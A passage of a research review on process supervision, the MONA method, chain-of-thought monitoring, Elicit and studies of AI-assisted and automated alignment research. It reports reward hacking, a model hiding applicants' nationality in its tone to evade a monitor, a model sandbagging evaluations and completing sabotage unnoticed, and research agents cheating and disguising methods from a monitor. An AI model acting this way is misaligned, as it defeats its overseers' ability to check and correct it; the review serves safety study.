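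DeepSeek also tried process reward models and lists the attempt among its failures, for three reasons. In general reasoning, it is hard to define a single step. It is also hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct, since models don't label steps well enough and people can't label enough of them. Finally, using a learned reward model encourages reward hacking, in which the model being trained finds ways to score well without doing what its developers wanted. Retraining the reward model to prevent this takes computing power and complicates the rest of training. DeepSeek did find process reward models good at ranking finished responses, which is how Lightman and colleagues had used theirs, and it cautioned that its failure didn't mean the approach couldn't work.

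The first two reasons are familiar from Ought's work. The third also led DeepSeek to avoid learned judges of final answers when it trained R1-Zero to reason, so it is not really an argument against supervising steps. R1-Zero had a reliable answer key, which Ought's harder cases lacked.

In 2022 Ought had described process-based and outcome-based systems as in a race, and thought it was "up in the air" which tasks each would win. It hoped that impressive results from feedback on steps would shift researchers' tastes. OpenAI's paper was about as impressive as Ought could have hoped for, but it doesn't seem to have changed tastes for long. Ought's more pessimistic expectation was right for mathematics and programming, where outcome-based training won.

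The race looks much less settled for tasks where nobody can check the answer, which include most conceptual alignment research. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that its checking methods don't extend well to open-ended writing, where correctness is partly a matter of judgement. For general requests, DeepSeek used reward models trained on human preferences, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of R1's final training stage, because using them for longer could lead to reward hacking. Such gaming of the measure had been Ought's main worry about advanced AI, and by 2025 it was already an ordinary engineering constraint.

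R1 also gives a small example of the pressure against readable steps. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek therefore rewarded R1 for keeping to one language, and found that this slightly reduced its performance. DeepSeek accepted the loss because people preferred the result, but a developer facing a larger loss might not.

### Approval in advance

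*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), from a group at Google DeepMind, kept a different part of Ought's idea. It addresses multi-step reward hacks, in which an early action looks harmless but sets up an undeserved reward later. An overseer may not notice such a plan, and so can't penalise it. The paper's method, myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, removes the incentive to learn such plans.

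In ordinary reinforcement learning, training favours the action at step *i* that leads to the largest total

rᵢ + γ·rᵢ₊₁ + γ²·rᵢ₊₂ + …

where γ, at most 1, sets how much later rewards count. Under MONA, training considers only

rᵢ + aᵢ

where *aᵢ* is the overseer's estimate, made before seeing any results, of how useful the action will be later on. The model can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer. This is quite close to an example from 2022, in which Ought imagined a business adviser that learns from decisions a well-equipped supervisor approves in foresight, and not from the profits that follow.

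In one experiment, a small Gemini model wrote test cases for a programming problem, then wrote a program to pass them. Another model scored the tests on whether they were valid and correct, but not on whether they covered the whole problem. Suppose that easy and thorough tests both earn 0.9, and that the programs written for them earn 1.0 and 0.6. Ordinary training adds the two scores, so it compares 1.9 with 1.5 and favours easy tests. MONA compares only the test scores, which are equal, so it doesn't push the model towards either kind of test. Ten training runs of each kind roughly followed this pattern. The ordinary models earned more reward, but the MONA models wrote better programs, as measured by a separate set of high-quality tests.

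Both methods had the same feedback on each step. That feedback didn't prevent the hack with ordinary training, because ordinary training also let the final result shape the earlier steps.

Another of the experiments resembles one of Ought's decompositions even more closely. A model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided whether to lend after seeing only the rewritten text. The experiment was set up so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70 per cent of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. After ordinary training, the model seldom triggered the monitor but scored higher than it could have without knowing the nationality, because it had learned to convey it through the tone of the rewritten text. It summarised the finances of a Welsh teacher with an income of $61,468 and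 expenses of $61,113 favourably. When Farquhar and colleagues changed her to an English teacher with the same figures, the model emphasised how little money she had left. The MONA model scored about as well as possible without the nationality, and changing the nationality did not affect its decisions.

Both steps in the loan task had a clear purpose, and only readable text passed between them, but this did not keep them honest once the final result influenced the training of both. This is good evidence for Ought's rule against training steps that way. The rule is easy to break by accident. When the researchers based approval on what a fixed copy of the model decided after reading the summary, the hidden signals came back. Some process reward models for AI agents do something similar. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* notes that developers often have to estimate whether an agent's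 step was right from the eventual outcome.

A model trained with MONA can't learn a brilliant plan unless its overseer recognises the plan as good. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that such a model could have found AlphaGo's famous 37th move against Lee Sedol, which baffled expert players at the time. MONA also doesn't stop a hack that fits into a single step, such as a program that lists the expected test outputs. Farquhar and colleagues recommended it only for much more capable future systems. The language-model experiments had only two steps each, so they provide little evidence about how MONA would work in a research project with hundreds.

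### Reading a model's reasoning

Reasoning models made a simpler precaution possible. A developer can train a model mainly on its answers and use a monitor, usually another model, to check its chain of thought for signs of deception or sabotage. This depends on not rewarding or penalising the reasoning during training, since a model that loses reward for writing down a bad plan may learn to stop writing it down. Farquhar and colleagues warn that training against a monitor can make misbehaviour harder to detect. Their loan experiment is weaker evidence for this than it appears, because in one run they rewarded mentions of nationality by mistake, and the model still hid the information in its tone.

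Developers have sometimes judged a model's reasoning during training. DeepSeek judged both the reasoning and the final summary when it trained R1 to be harmless, though it judged only the summary when training R1 to be helpful, to interfere as little as possible with the reasoning.

In mid-2025 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and several colleagues helped write a paper that called chain-of-thought monitoring valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks*. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on 3 September with the model GPT-6 Astra, reports that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what appears in its chain of thought and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform on evaluations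 without detection, and it sometimes completed sabotage tasks unnoticed. The model card calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial", according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

OpenAI gives some reasons not to overinterpret this. Most of the evidence comes from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring. It found no sign that Astra hides messages in innocent-looking text, which suggests that the risk may be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning. It also judges Astra better aligned overall. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. This would be more reassuring if monitoring had stayed as good. If the flags depend partly on the chain of thought, a drop in the monitor's catch rate from 90 to 60 per cent of incidents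 would cut flags by a third with no change in behaviour.

By September 2026, a model's written reasoning was still worth reading, particularly for catching ordinary mistakes and careless misconduct, but it was not dependable against a model trying to evade the reader. OpenAI drew a similar conclusion and wanted ways to audit models without relying on the chain of thought. But it was also monitoring the chain of thought more widely than before, including for all of Astra's use of tools for outside customers.

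The text could also become less informative for reasons unrelated to deception. Astra reportedly uses a looped design, which runs its calculation through the same layers several times and so can do more work between written words. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026), several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than about other companies copying and extending the design until nobody could follow the reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard. Ought's separate calls at least forced information through text between steps, which is not guaranteed when a single model writes a running commentary.

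### Elicit as a company

Elicit left Ought in September 2023. Ought's board sold the intellectual property to a new public benefit corporation, and most of the staff moved there. The board members were Owen Cotton-Barratt; Owain Evans, who had written up Ought's early experiments; and Paul Christiano, whose work on iterated amplification had inspired those experiments. Ought kept a stake in the company and expected to do very little for the next few years, though it might resume work if Elicit made money for its investors (Ought, 2023). Ought, which had set out to test factored cognition, more or less stopped operating, and its research continued only as far as Elicit's product needed it.

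The new company had raised $9 million, and Elicit reported more than 200,000 users a month, up from about 10,000 a year earlier. In 2025 it raised another $22 million at a valuation of $100 million. Elicit announced that it by then had more than 400,000 monthly users and planned to expand from academic research into decision-making in business and government. On its home page in October 2026, Elicit claims to be trusted by "over 5 million researchers", a figure that presumably counts everyone who has ever used it and can't be compared with the monthly ones.

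Elicit now does much more than run a chain of about ten subtasks. It searches 138 million papers and 545,000 clinical trials, writes reports with a citation for each sentence, and helps with screening and data extraction for systematic reviews, which try to find every study on a question. A research agent gathers evidence from papers, public data and the user's own documents, and turns it into tables, figures or slides. Other companies' software can call Elicit directly. In *AI-powered research is now multiplayer*, Mohanty and Annamalai (2026) describe features that let a team save and reuse an expert's way of working. They argue that much of research expertise lies in how people reach an answer, such as which sources they check and what evidence they put first. Ought had made much the same argument about literature reviews.

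Elicit has kept describing its work as process supervision. In October 2023 it said it was "built using process supervision" to avoid introducing risks of its own. In January 2025, the month of DeepSeek's paper, the company argued that reinforcement learning could not deliver safe, long-term intelligence. In 2026 its founders, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun, explained process supervision in *Radically Better Reasoning*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution, and discussed whether legible reasoning might outperform "neuralese", a nickname for reasoning a model does in its internal numbers instead of words.

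But the term now covers a looser design. Elicit calls its reasoning systematic if it follows a deliberate plan, whether the plan exists beforehand or the system writes it as it works. Ought had foreseen this in 2022. But nobody can approve a plan in advance if the agent writes it after the user asks the question. And if a step runs on a reasoning model that learned from final answers, the step may have a clear purpose while the reasoning inside it is as hard to vouch for as the reasoning in any other developer's system.

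### Elicit's accuracy

Librarians and reviewers judge a search by its sensitivity, or recall, which is the share of all relevant papers that it finds, and its precision, which is the share of its results that are relevant. According to the AI Search Evidence Wiki, which collects studies of AI tools for academic searching, Elicit has had higher precision but lower sensitivity than the searches behind completed reviews. Elicit's results have also varied when people repeated a search.

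The difference can be large in practice. In an invented example with 100 relevant papers, a librarian's search returns 2,000 papers, 95 of them relevant, and an AI tool returns 100, 40 of them relevant. The tool's precision is 40 per cent and the librarian's is under 5 per cent, so using the tool saves days of screening. Someone who wants a quick overview would be right to prefer the tool, but someone using it for a systematic review would miss 60 relevant studies, and the missed studies may not be a random sample.

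Elicit's own measurements are more favourable. Prasad (2026), in *Comparing Elicit to Web Search APIs*, tested Elicit against Exa, Brave, Parallel and Perplexity on BioASQ, a standard set of biomedical questions. Elicit found 60.3 per cent of the relevant papers in its first 50 results, and the next-best system found 40.3 per cent. Prasad works for Elicit, but he made the comparison fairer by limiting the other systems to academic sources, so that ordinary web pages wouldn't use up their 50 places. Even so, Elicit missed about two in five relevant papers, and searching had also been the weak point in Ought's experiments of January 2023.

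According to the wiki, evaluations have found that data extraction is imperfectly accurate and that its accuracy varies with the field and the kind of evidence. A person therefore still has to check the results, which reduces the time saved. Elicit cites researchers who report time savings of up to 80 per cent on systematic reviews. If checking took half as long as doing the review by hand, an 80 per cent saving would fall to 30 per cent.

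The wiki's findings on judging study quality are more relevant to Ought's original idea. General-purpose language models working alone have not been good enough at assessing the risk of bias, which was one of the steps in Ought's procedure for the question about iron supplements. Combining human and model judgements may help with simple checklists, but the benefit falls sharply when the assessment depends on context. Splitting a review into steps shows where judgement is needed, but it may not make that judgement easier.

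Users also see less of the process than the word "transparent" might suggest. The University of British Columbia's wiki says it is unclear what happens inside Elicit's "black box". It recommends Elicit for finding a few good papers at the start of a project, but not as the only tool for a systematic review. Readers can use the citation for each sentence to check what Elicit included, but not to find what it left out.

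All of this concerns medicine and neighbouring fields, and evidence that alignment researchers use Elicit is thin. Its October 2023 post names technical alignment research as one purpose, alongside AI policy and helping people to act more wisely. That year's funding announcement lists OpenAI among the companies whose researchers used Elicit, but doesn't mention what they used it for. The user figures don't separate alignment researchers from other users. The company's tests use biomedical questions, and the founders turned to the life sciences when discussing the tool's uses in a 2026 interview. Ought had said it would steer the tool towards safety research, but there is little sign that the company did so.

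Some of Elicit's features would be as useful to an experimental alignment researcher as to any other machine learning researcher. One example question in the 2023 announcement asked for all the datasets that people had used to study logical reasoning, a list at least as useful for making models more capable as for alignment. Elicit searches academic papers, but much of the literature on conceptual alignment is still in forum posts. A researcher can upload those posts, but has to find out first which ones matter.

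## Assisted and delegated research in measured studies, 2024 to 2026

The proposals of 2022 and 2023 included few controlled measurements of people at work. Later researchers measured such work directly, but mostly in programming, classification and automatically scored tasks. Their results apply to conceptual alignment research only as far as it resembles those tasks.

Studies can compare a person using AI with the same person working alone, which shows whether the AI helps, or with the AI working alone, which shows whether the person still adds anything. The two comparisons are easy to confuse. If a person scores 60 on a task, an AI scores 80 and the two together score 75, the AI has helped the person but would have done better alone. "Cyborg Periods" required the pair to outperform both the person alone and the AI alone. Kees and janus would have accepted a pair that did somewhat worse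 than the AI alone for the sake of safety, but a laboratory in a hurry might not.

### Developers with and without AI

METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran a randomised trial in the first half of 2025 comparing people working with and without AI. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial, in which 16 developers worked on 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, in large open-source projects. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and a typical task took them about two hours.

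Each developer first listed the tasks and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI on it. Because the developers had defined the tasks in advance, AI couldn't improve the result merely by producing longer code or splitting the work into more pieces. When the rules allowed AI, developers mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, but they were free to ignore it. METR measured

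S = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

so a negative number means that AI saved time.

The developers took 19 per cent longer with AI than without it. They had expected it to cut their time by 24 per cent, and after the trial they still believed it had cut it by 20 per cent. Economics experts had predicted a saving of 39 per cent, and machine learning experts 38 per cent.

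The slowdown is uncertain, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 per cent. The setting was also unusual, because the developers knew their projects extremely well and the projects had strict standards and averaged more than a million lines of code. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations, found evidence for five, and warned that many of the factors were specific to this setting. The tools used in the study are also long out of date.

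The developers' misjudgement may matter for longer than the slowdown. Much of the evidence for research assistants comes from users' own reports, such as the one or two hours a week that Elicit's users told Ought they saved. The developers in METR's trial recorded their own time and had just worked both with and without AI, yet they misjudged its effect by about 40 percentage points. A theorist who feels that a model has sped up their thinking has much less evidence for checking whether it did.

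### People who won't work without AI

METR started a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks. In February, METR (2026) reported that the returning developers now took 18 per cent less time with AI, with an interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more. The new developers took 4 per cent less, with an interval from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more. Both intervals include zero effect, but METR thought the real savings were probably larger, because the trial was losing the people and tasks that AI helped most.

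More developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. Among those who took part, 30 to 50 per cent said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided any task that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI saves 10 per cent of the time on eight of them and 70 per cent on the other two. The average saving is 22 per cent, but if the developer withholds those two tasks, the trial measures a saving of only 10 per cent.

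Other problems made the estimate less reliable. METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some people from taking part. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Others ran several AI agents at once or did something else while an agent worked, so they found it hard to say how long a task had taken. METR called the data only very weak evidence of how much AI was helping by then.

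A trial like this needs people who are willing to work without AI, and they get harder to find as AI becomes more useful. But reluctance to work without AI doesn't prove that AI helps, since the developers in the first trial were wrongly convinced that it did.

METR (2026) then surveyed people more carefully, asking about speed and value separately. Between February and April, it surveyed 349 technical workers, including 71 researchers and 129 academics and PhD students. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive display of their data in an hour instead of a week, but this adds little value if the project hardly needed the display. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, while three questions about the value of their work gave medians between 1.4 and 2 times.

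A researcher like Wentworth, who spent far more time choosing experiments than coding them, could truthfully report coding much faster but producing almost no additional value.

There are good reasons to doubt even the lower figures. Only about 2 per cent of the people METR emailed responded. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial. METR looked closely at seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could see public work from two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain. The median respondent thought that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when the earlier trial was measuring a slowdown. The two results don't strictly contradict each other, because the people and the quantities were different, but the contrast is another reason for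 doubt.

### Deciding and creating

The other comparison, with AI alone, has been studied for longer. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The paper expressed the results as Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation.

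On average, people with AI did clearly better than people alone (*g* = 0.64). But they did worse than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone (*g* = −0.23, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.39 to −0.07).

This average combines opposite results, depending on whether people or the AI did better alone. When people did better, the two together outperformed either alone (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI did better, the two together did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). In one set of experiments, people classified birds correctly 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent, and the two together 90 per cent. With fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent, and the two together 69 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the AI, while people who are bad at it don't. These results fit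 "Cyborg Periods" and support the warning in *The Compleat Cybornaut* that a model doesn't make up for its user's lack of knowledge.

The effect also differed by kind of task, and this difference was statistically clear. When participants chose from a fixed set of options, combining people and AI lowered performance (*g* = −0.27). When they created something open-ended, such as a text or an image, the estimate was positive (*g* = 0.19), but it rested on only 34 results and its interval included zero. Research with Loom involves both kinds of task, since the person and the model create a text together and the person repeatedly chooses among options. The creation result is more encouraging for cyborgism, but how far it applies to Loom depends largely on whether choosing a paragraph is more like writing or more like spotting a fake review.

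In more than 95 per cent of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Only three experiments assigned people and AI separate parts of the task in advance, too few to show whether this works better. Telling people how confident the AI was, or explaining its answer, made no significant difference on average. This is a problem for any tool that relies on people inspecting the AI's reasons, as Elicit did.

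A reanalysis of the same 74 papers, *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, offers a possible explanation. Most of the experiments didn't tell participants whether their answers were right. Those that did tended to get better combined results, though the evidence was tentative. AI explanations were associated with better combined results when participants also got this feedback, and with worse results when they didn't. People may need to learn when the AI was wrong before its explanations help them much. Alignment theorists seldom get this feedback, though medical reviewers and programmers often do.

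The AI used in these experiments is now outdated. GPT-4 came out less than four months before the end of the period covered by the search. Later models are better at many of the tasks, so if Vaccaro's pattern holds, a person would improve the result on fewer of them. But better models wouldn't necessarily affect the tasks at which experts still outperform them.

### Automated alignment researchers

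In August 2026 a study tested AI on alignment research itself. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave AI agents small language models that misbehaved in known ways and had them find training methods to reduce the misbehaviour. Jan Kirchner had worked on the AI Safety Camp team's survey and dataset in 2022 and was by now at Anthropic. The agents worked on ten failures, one at a time:

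| Failure | What the model does wrong |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives up a true answer because the user believes something else |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with a harmful request when a trick prompt disguises it |
| Prompt injection | Obeys an instruction hidden in a document or a tool's output |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert steps to gain an advantage it doesn't need |
| Deception | Asserts, under pressure, what it otherwise treats as false |
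| Hallucination | Makes claims that the source it was given doesn't support |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group determine what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know |

For each failure, the process went like this:

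1. Four agents surveyed earlier research and wrote up the methods they found.
2. Five research agents, each running on Claude Opus 4.8, read the survey and one another's results. Each then chose a method to try.
3. The agent described the method and the reasons for it in a short paper. It had to do this before seeing any results, so that it couldn't invent a justification afterwards.
4. A monitor, also running on Opus 4.8, read the code. It rejected methods that used benchmark data or copied the outputs of a stronger model.
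5. The agent trained the small model for about half an hour on one chip.
6. A separate program scored the trained model and posted the result for all five agents, who then tried something else. This continued for up to 48 hours.

The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

closed = (score − original score) / (1 − original score)

A model that improves from 0.5 to 0.7 has closed 0.4 of the gap. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this figure over three to five benchmarks. One weak result lowers the geometric mean more than it lowers the ordinary average. If a method closes 0.6 of the gap on two benchmarks and 0.05 on a third, the ordinary average is about 0.42 but the geometric mean is 0.26. If it makes no progress on one benchmark, its score is zero. The evaluator also disqualified any method that clearly made the model worse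 at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

The agents made progress on all ten failures. In each case, their top method also improved the model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Their selected methods usually also reduced the bad behaviour in longer, open-ended conversations, and still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

Using several benchmarks was important because a strong result on one could be misleading. When Chen and colleagues scored a team on only one test of prompt injection, its best method closed 71 per cent of the gap. On two other tests of the same failure, the method closed 2 per cent of the gap on one and widened it by 12 per cent on the other.

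### Twenty-eight researchers and their ideas

To compare the agents with people, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers. Each researcher had at least a year's experience in technical AI safety (2.5 years on average) and had written a paper on at least one of the failures. They had up to eight hours for each idea and could use AI to find papers and help write up the proposal, but the idea had to be their own. The study's staff then implemented each idea and tested it three times. The researchers covered seven of the ten failures. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after the agents had searched for an average of 6.4 hours.

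Chen and colleagues declined to call this a direct comparison. The agents could try a method, see its score and improve it, whereas the researchers submitted a plan and never saw its score. The agents' figure was also the best of about 150 scored attempts, and the best of many noisy scores is usually partly luck. If all the methods were equally good and their scores differed only by noise, the best of 150 would still be about 2.6 standard deviations above the average, while the best of four, roughly the number of human ideas per failure, would be about one above. For three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the check on the model's abilities and scored above zero, so the agents had very little to beat. The researchers may also not have been the strongest in the field.

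The study does show that agents can try far more methods than people can. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers received $150. Chen and colleagues suggest that people could choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine the best ones. This would leave people in charge of what to measure, whereas cyborgism also required them to direct the individual steps.

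They also compared agents that had human direction with agents that had none. In 30 runs, the agents had to implement one of the human ideas faithfully before they could change or abandon it. In another 30, they chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well. This is one of the few recent comparisons of human-guided and unguided AI on alignment tasks. The guidance was a single written idea at the start, whereas a person using Loom steers throughout the work, so the result is better evidence about giving an agent a good brief than about steering it.

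Human ideas didn't keep the search varied for long either. Chen and colleagues sorted the methods for preventing jailbreaks into eight families and measured their variety by entropy, which would be 3 bits if all eight were equally common. Teams whose five agents each started from a different human idea began at 1.9 bits, and teams that shared one idea began at 1.5. The difference disappeared within about 20 methods, and every team later settled near 0.4 bits. On sycophancy, 98 per cent of methods used the same basic approach.

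Kees and janus valued variety in a model's output, but these agents' scores kept rising without it. In two other tests, the agents could train only methods that another model judged surprising. The winning methods became more novel than the human ideas and did at least as well on the benchmarks. In the open-ended conversations, the novel method was much better at reducing power seeking but worse at reducing sycophancy. Variety probably matters less when the literature already contains good methods and a score can be used to choose between them, but early work on a half-formed concept has neither the methods nor the score.

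### Cheating and unmeasured failures

Chen and colleagues also checked the agents' work for cheating and confirmed it in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try to get a higher score by chance. In ten, it made training data that imitated a benchmark. In eight, some of which overlap with the others, it tried to disguise a forbidden method from the monitor. Only one of the 39, a resubmission that scored higher by chance, reached the top three on its leaderboard, and none became a reported result.

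The monitor read the agents' written reasoning as well as their actions, and the agents often stated their intentions openly. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that these agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection. Opus 4.8 also ran the research agents, approved their code and confirmed the suspected cheating, so any cheating it didn't recognise could have got past every check.

In a further experiment, the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of Anthropic's alignment training. After about 60 hours, the trained model scored 65 per cent on an audit of the ten failures, compared with 72 per cent for the released model. This training used only about 2,400 examples, but Anthropic's full training has to deal with many problems that the audit didn't measure.

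All of this depends on having something to measure, and a new kind of failure has no benchmark until somebody notices it and builds one. Chen and colleagues say their results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise, and they didn't check whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks.

The results also leave open whether agents would speed up alignment research more than capabilities research. The agents did alignment research, but the same loop of proposing, training and scoring works on capabilities, where scores are easier to get. Other teams' agents have already outperformed human experts at making small language models train more efficiently. Chen and colleagues worry that automated alignment research could progress more slowly than automated capabilities research, because some alignment failures may appear only after an agent has worked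 for days.

### Two rejected papers

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave the same model, Opus 4.8, research questions that had no automatic score. The questions came from two unpublished papers that people had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. One was about the characters, or "personas", that language models take on, and how far developers can control them. The other was how to detect when a model for tables of data is receiving data unlike its training data. An agent had six days for each question, with $3,000 to run the model and more money for experiments. The original researchers then reviewed the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

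They rejected both papers. The one on personas scored 2 out of 6 and the other scored 1. Kirgis and colleagues said programming was not the reason. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People fixed one bug in the software that ran the agents and otherwise helped only with practical matters such as passwords, a one-day extension and a request for clearer writing. Most of the collaborators Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had wrongly expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors.

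The agents failed mainly at judgement. Their first hypotheses resembled the original researchers', but the agents tested them on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and gave up when the results were negative. The agent working on personas had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The agent working on tables tried a few signals inside the model, found nothing, and concluded that no such signal could help, which the researcher who reviewed it called a "huge leap". Both agents used less than half of their budget for running the model.

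The agents could send drafts to an AI reviewer, but its criticism did not fix their papers, and it never recommended acceptance in 15 rounds of revision. It found many of the faults that the human reviewers later found, including the hand-picked examples, but listed them among many minor complaints. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of running the better experiments they needed. One human reviewer said the resulting paper was so heavily hedged that it obscured what the agent had done.

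Respondents to the 2022 survey wanted an AI that would criticise their drafts, and these runs suggest that finding faults is easier than deciding which ones are fatal. Kirgis and colleagues couldn't tell whether the AI reviewer recognised bad work or rejected everything, because it had no good paper to review.

Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The reviewers had also spent months answering the same questions themselves and may have preferred their own approach. A repeat of one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced much the same failures. The result may not hold for newer models, which Kirgis and colleagues planned to test.

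Both studies used Opus 4.8, so model capability doesn't explain the difference between them. Chen's agents had about 150 scored attempts at each problem and could see immediately whether a change had helped. Kirgis's agents had to judge themselves whether an idea was worth pursuing. Conceptual alignment research is more like Kirgis's study, though the agents there could run experiments, which a theorist often can't.

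The agents misjudged when to drop an idea, which objection to take seriously and when the work was finished. Cyborgism leaves these decisions to the person. Under Vaccaro's pattern, an expert who still makes such decisions better than the agent should improve its work. However, Kirgis and colleagues had no group in which a researcher steered the agent as it worked, so they didn't measure how much steering would have helped.

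### The laboratories' own claims

OpenAI and Anthropic have also described how much AI helps with their own work. Kirgis and colleagues note that in July 2026 OpenAI advertised that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped train a smaller model and saved researchers several weeks. But OpenAI didn't mention this in the model's 81-page system card.

According to METR, Anthropic's surveys of its own staff in its reports on Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 each had fewer than 20 respondents, though a later poll on Mythos had 130. METR also suspects that respondents to such surveys overestimate the gain from AI. They may count all the time their current tasks would have taken without it, even for tasks they would not otherwise have attempted.

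These claims could still be roughly right, because a laboratory has many well-defined tasks and can arrange its work to suit its agents. Kirgis and colleagues instead chose questions that needed original research. But neither a faster training project nor a general gain in productivity shows how much AI helped with alignment research.

### Errors that nobody can score

In May 2026 four researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute argued in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) that success on measurable tasks could make people too confident about the rest. They assume that the AI agents are not trying to sabotage anything, but think the agents could still convince their developers that a dangerous model is safe. The paper covers the kind of work that the measured studies mostly leave out, though it presents an argument rather than measurements.

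Bowkis and colleagues distinguish "crisp" tasks, such as proving a theorem, from "fuzzy" ones, where experts may disagree about what counts as a good answer. Some fuzzy tasks, such as saying whether a picture contains a bus, are easy to supervise. Fuzzy tasks are dangerous when human judgement is wrong in a consistent direction. If developers train an agent on people's approval of its work, it learns to avoid only the mistakes people notice. Agents may also make mistakes that no human would make, so reviewers don't look for them.

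Alignment research depends heavily on such judgements. Developers can't safely test whether a powerful model would misuse an opportunity to do serious harm, so they study substitutes, such as how honestly it behaves in an artificial test. Somebody then has to judge how well the results predict what the model would do with a real opportunity. Chen's single test of prompt injection is a small example of how that judgement can go wrong, and the error was easy to expose only because other tests already existed.

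The evidence then has to be combined. Suppose that someone starts out thinking it equally likely that a new model is scheming or not, and reads ten papers that each favour "not scheming" by two to one. If the papers are independent, the odds become 2¹⁰ to 1, and the probability of scheming falls to about 0.1 per cent. But suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that all ten rely on the same false assumption and tell the reader nothing. Then the probability is about

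0.8 × 0.001 + 0.2 × 0.5 ≈ 0.10

or a hundred times higher, even if every paper is correct given its assumption. Papers by copies of one model are especially likely to share assumptions, and there may be too many of them for people to read closely.

Splitting up the question, as Ought proposed, doesn't avoid this. Some parts will still need difficult judgements, and combining the answers already caused trouble in Ought's film-review experiment.

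Human researchers make shared mistakes too, and Bowkis and colleagues give the nineteenth-century belief in a luminiferous aether as an example. Physicists eventually corrected that mistake by experiment, but with a powerful AI system, the first clear evidence of a mistake might be the harm it does. Their claim that agents' errors will be harder to find than people's is plausible, but Kirgis's results don't yet support it. In those runs, the agents gave up attractive claims when the evidence went against them, and the experts found the remaining faults without much trouble. However, those experts had spent months on the same question, and a laboratory that delegates a new problem may have nobody who knows it that well.

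Bowkis and colleagues suggest an experiment that comes closer to testing the bet of 2022 and 2023. Non-experts would work with AI agents on research problems that experts had already solved but whose solutions the models had not seen. The experimenters would vary how people and agents shared the work and how they reviewed it, then check which arrangement most often led to the right answer. Like Ought's experiments, it would need problems with known answers.
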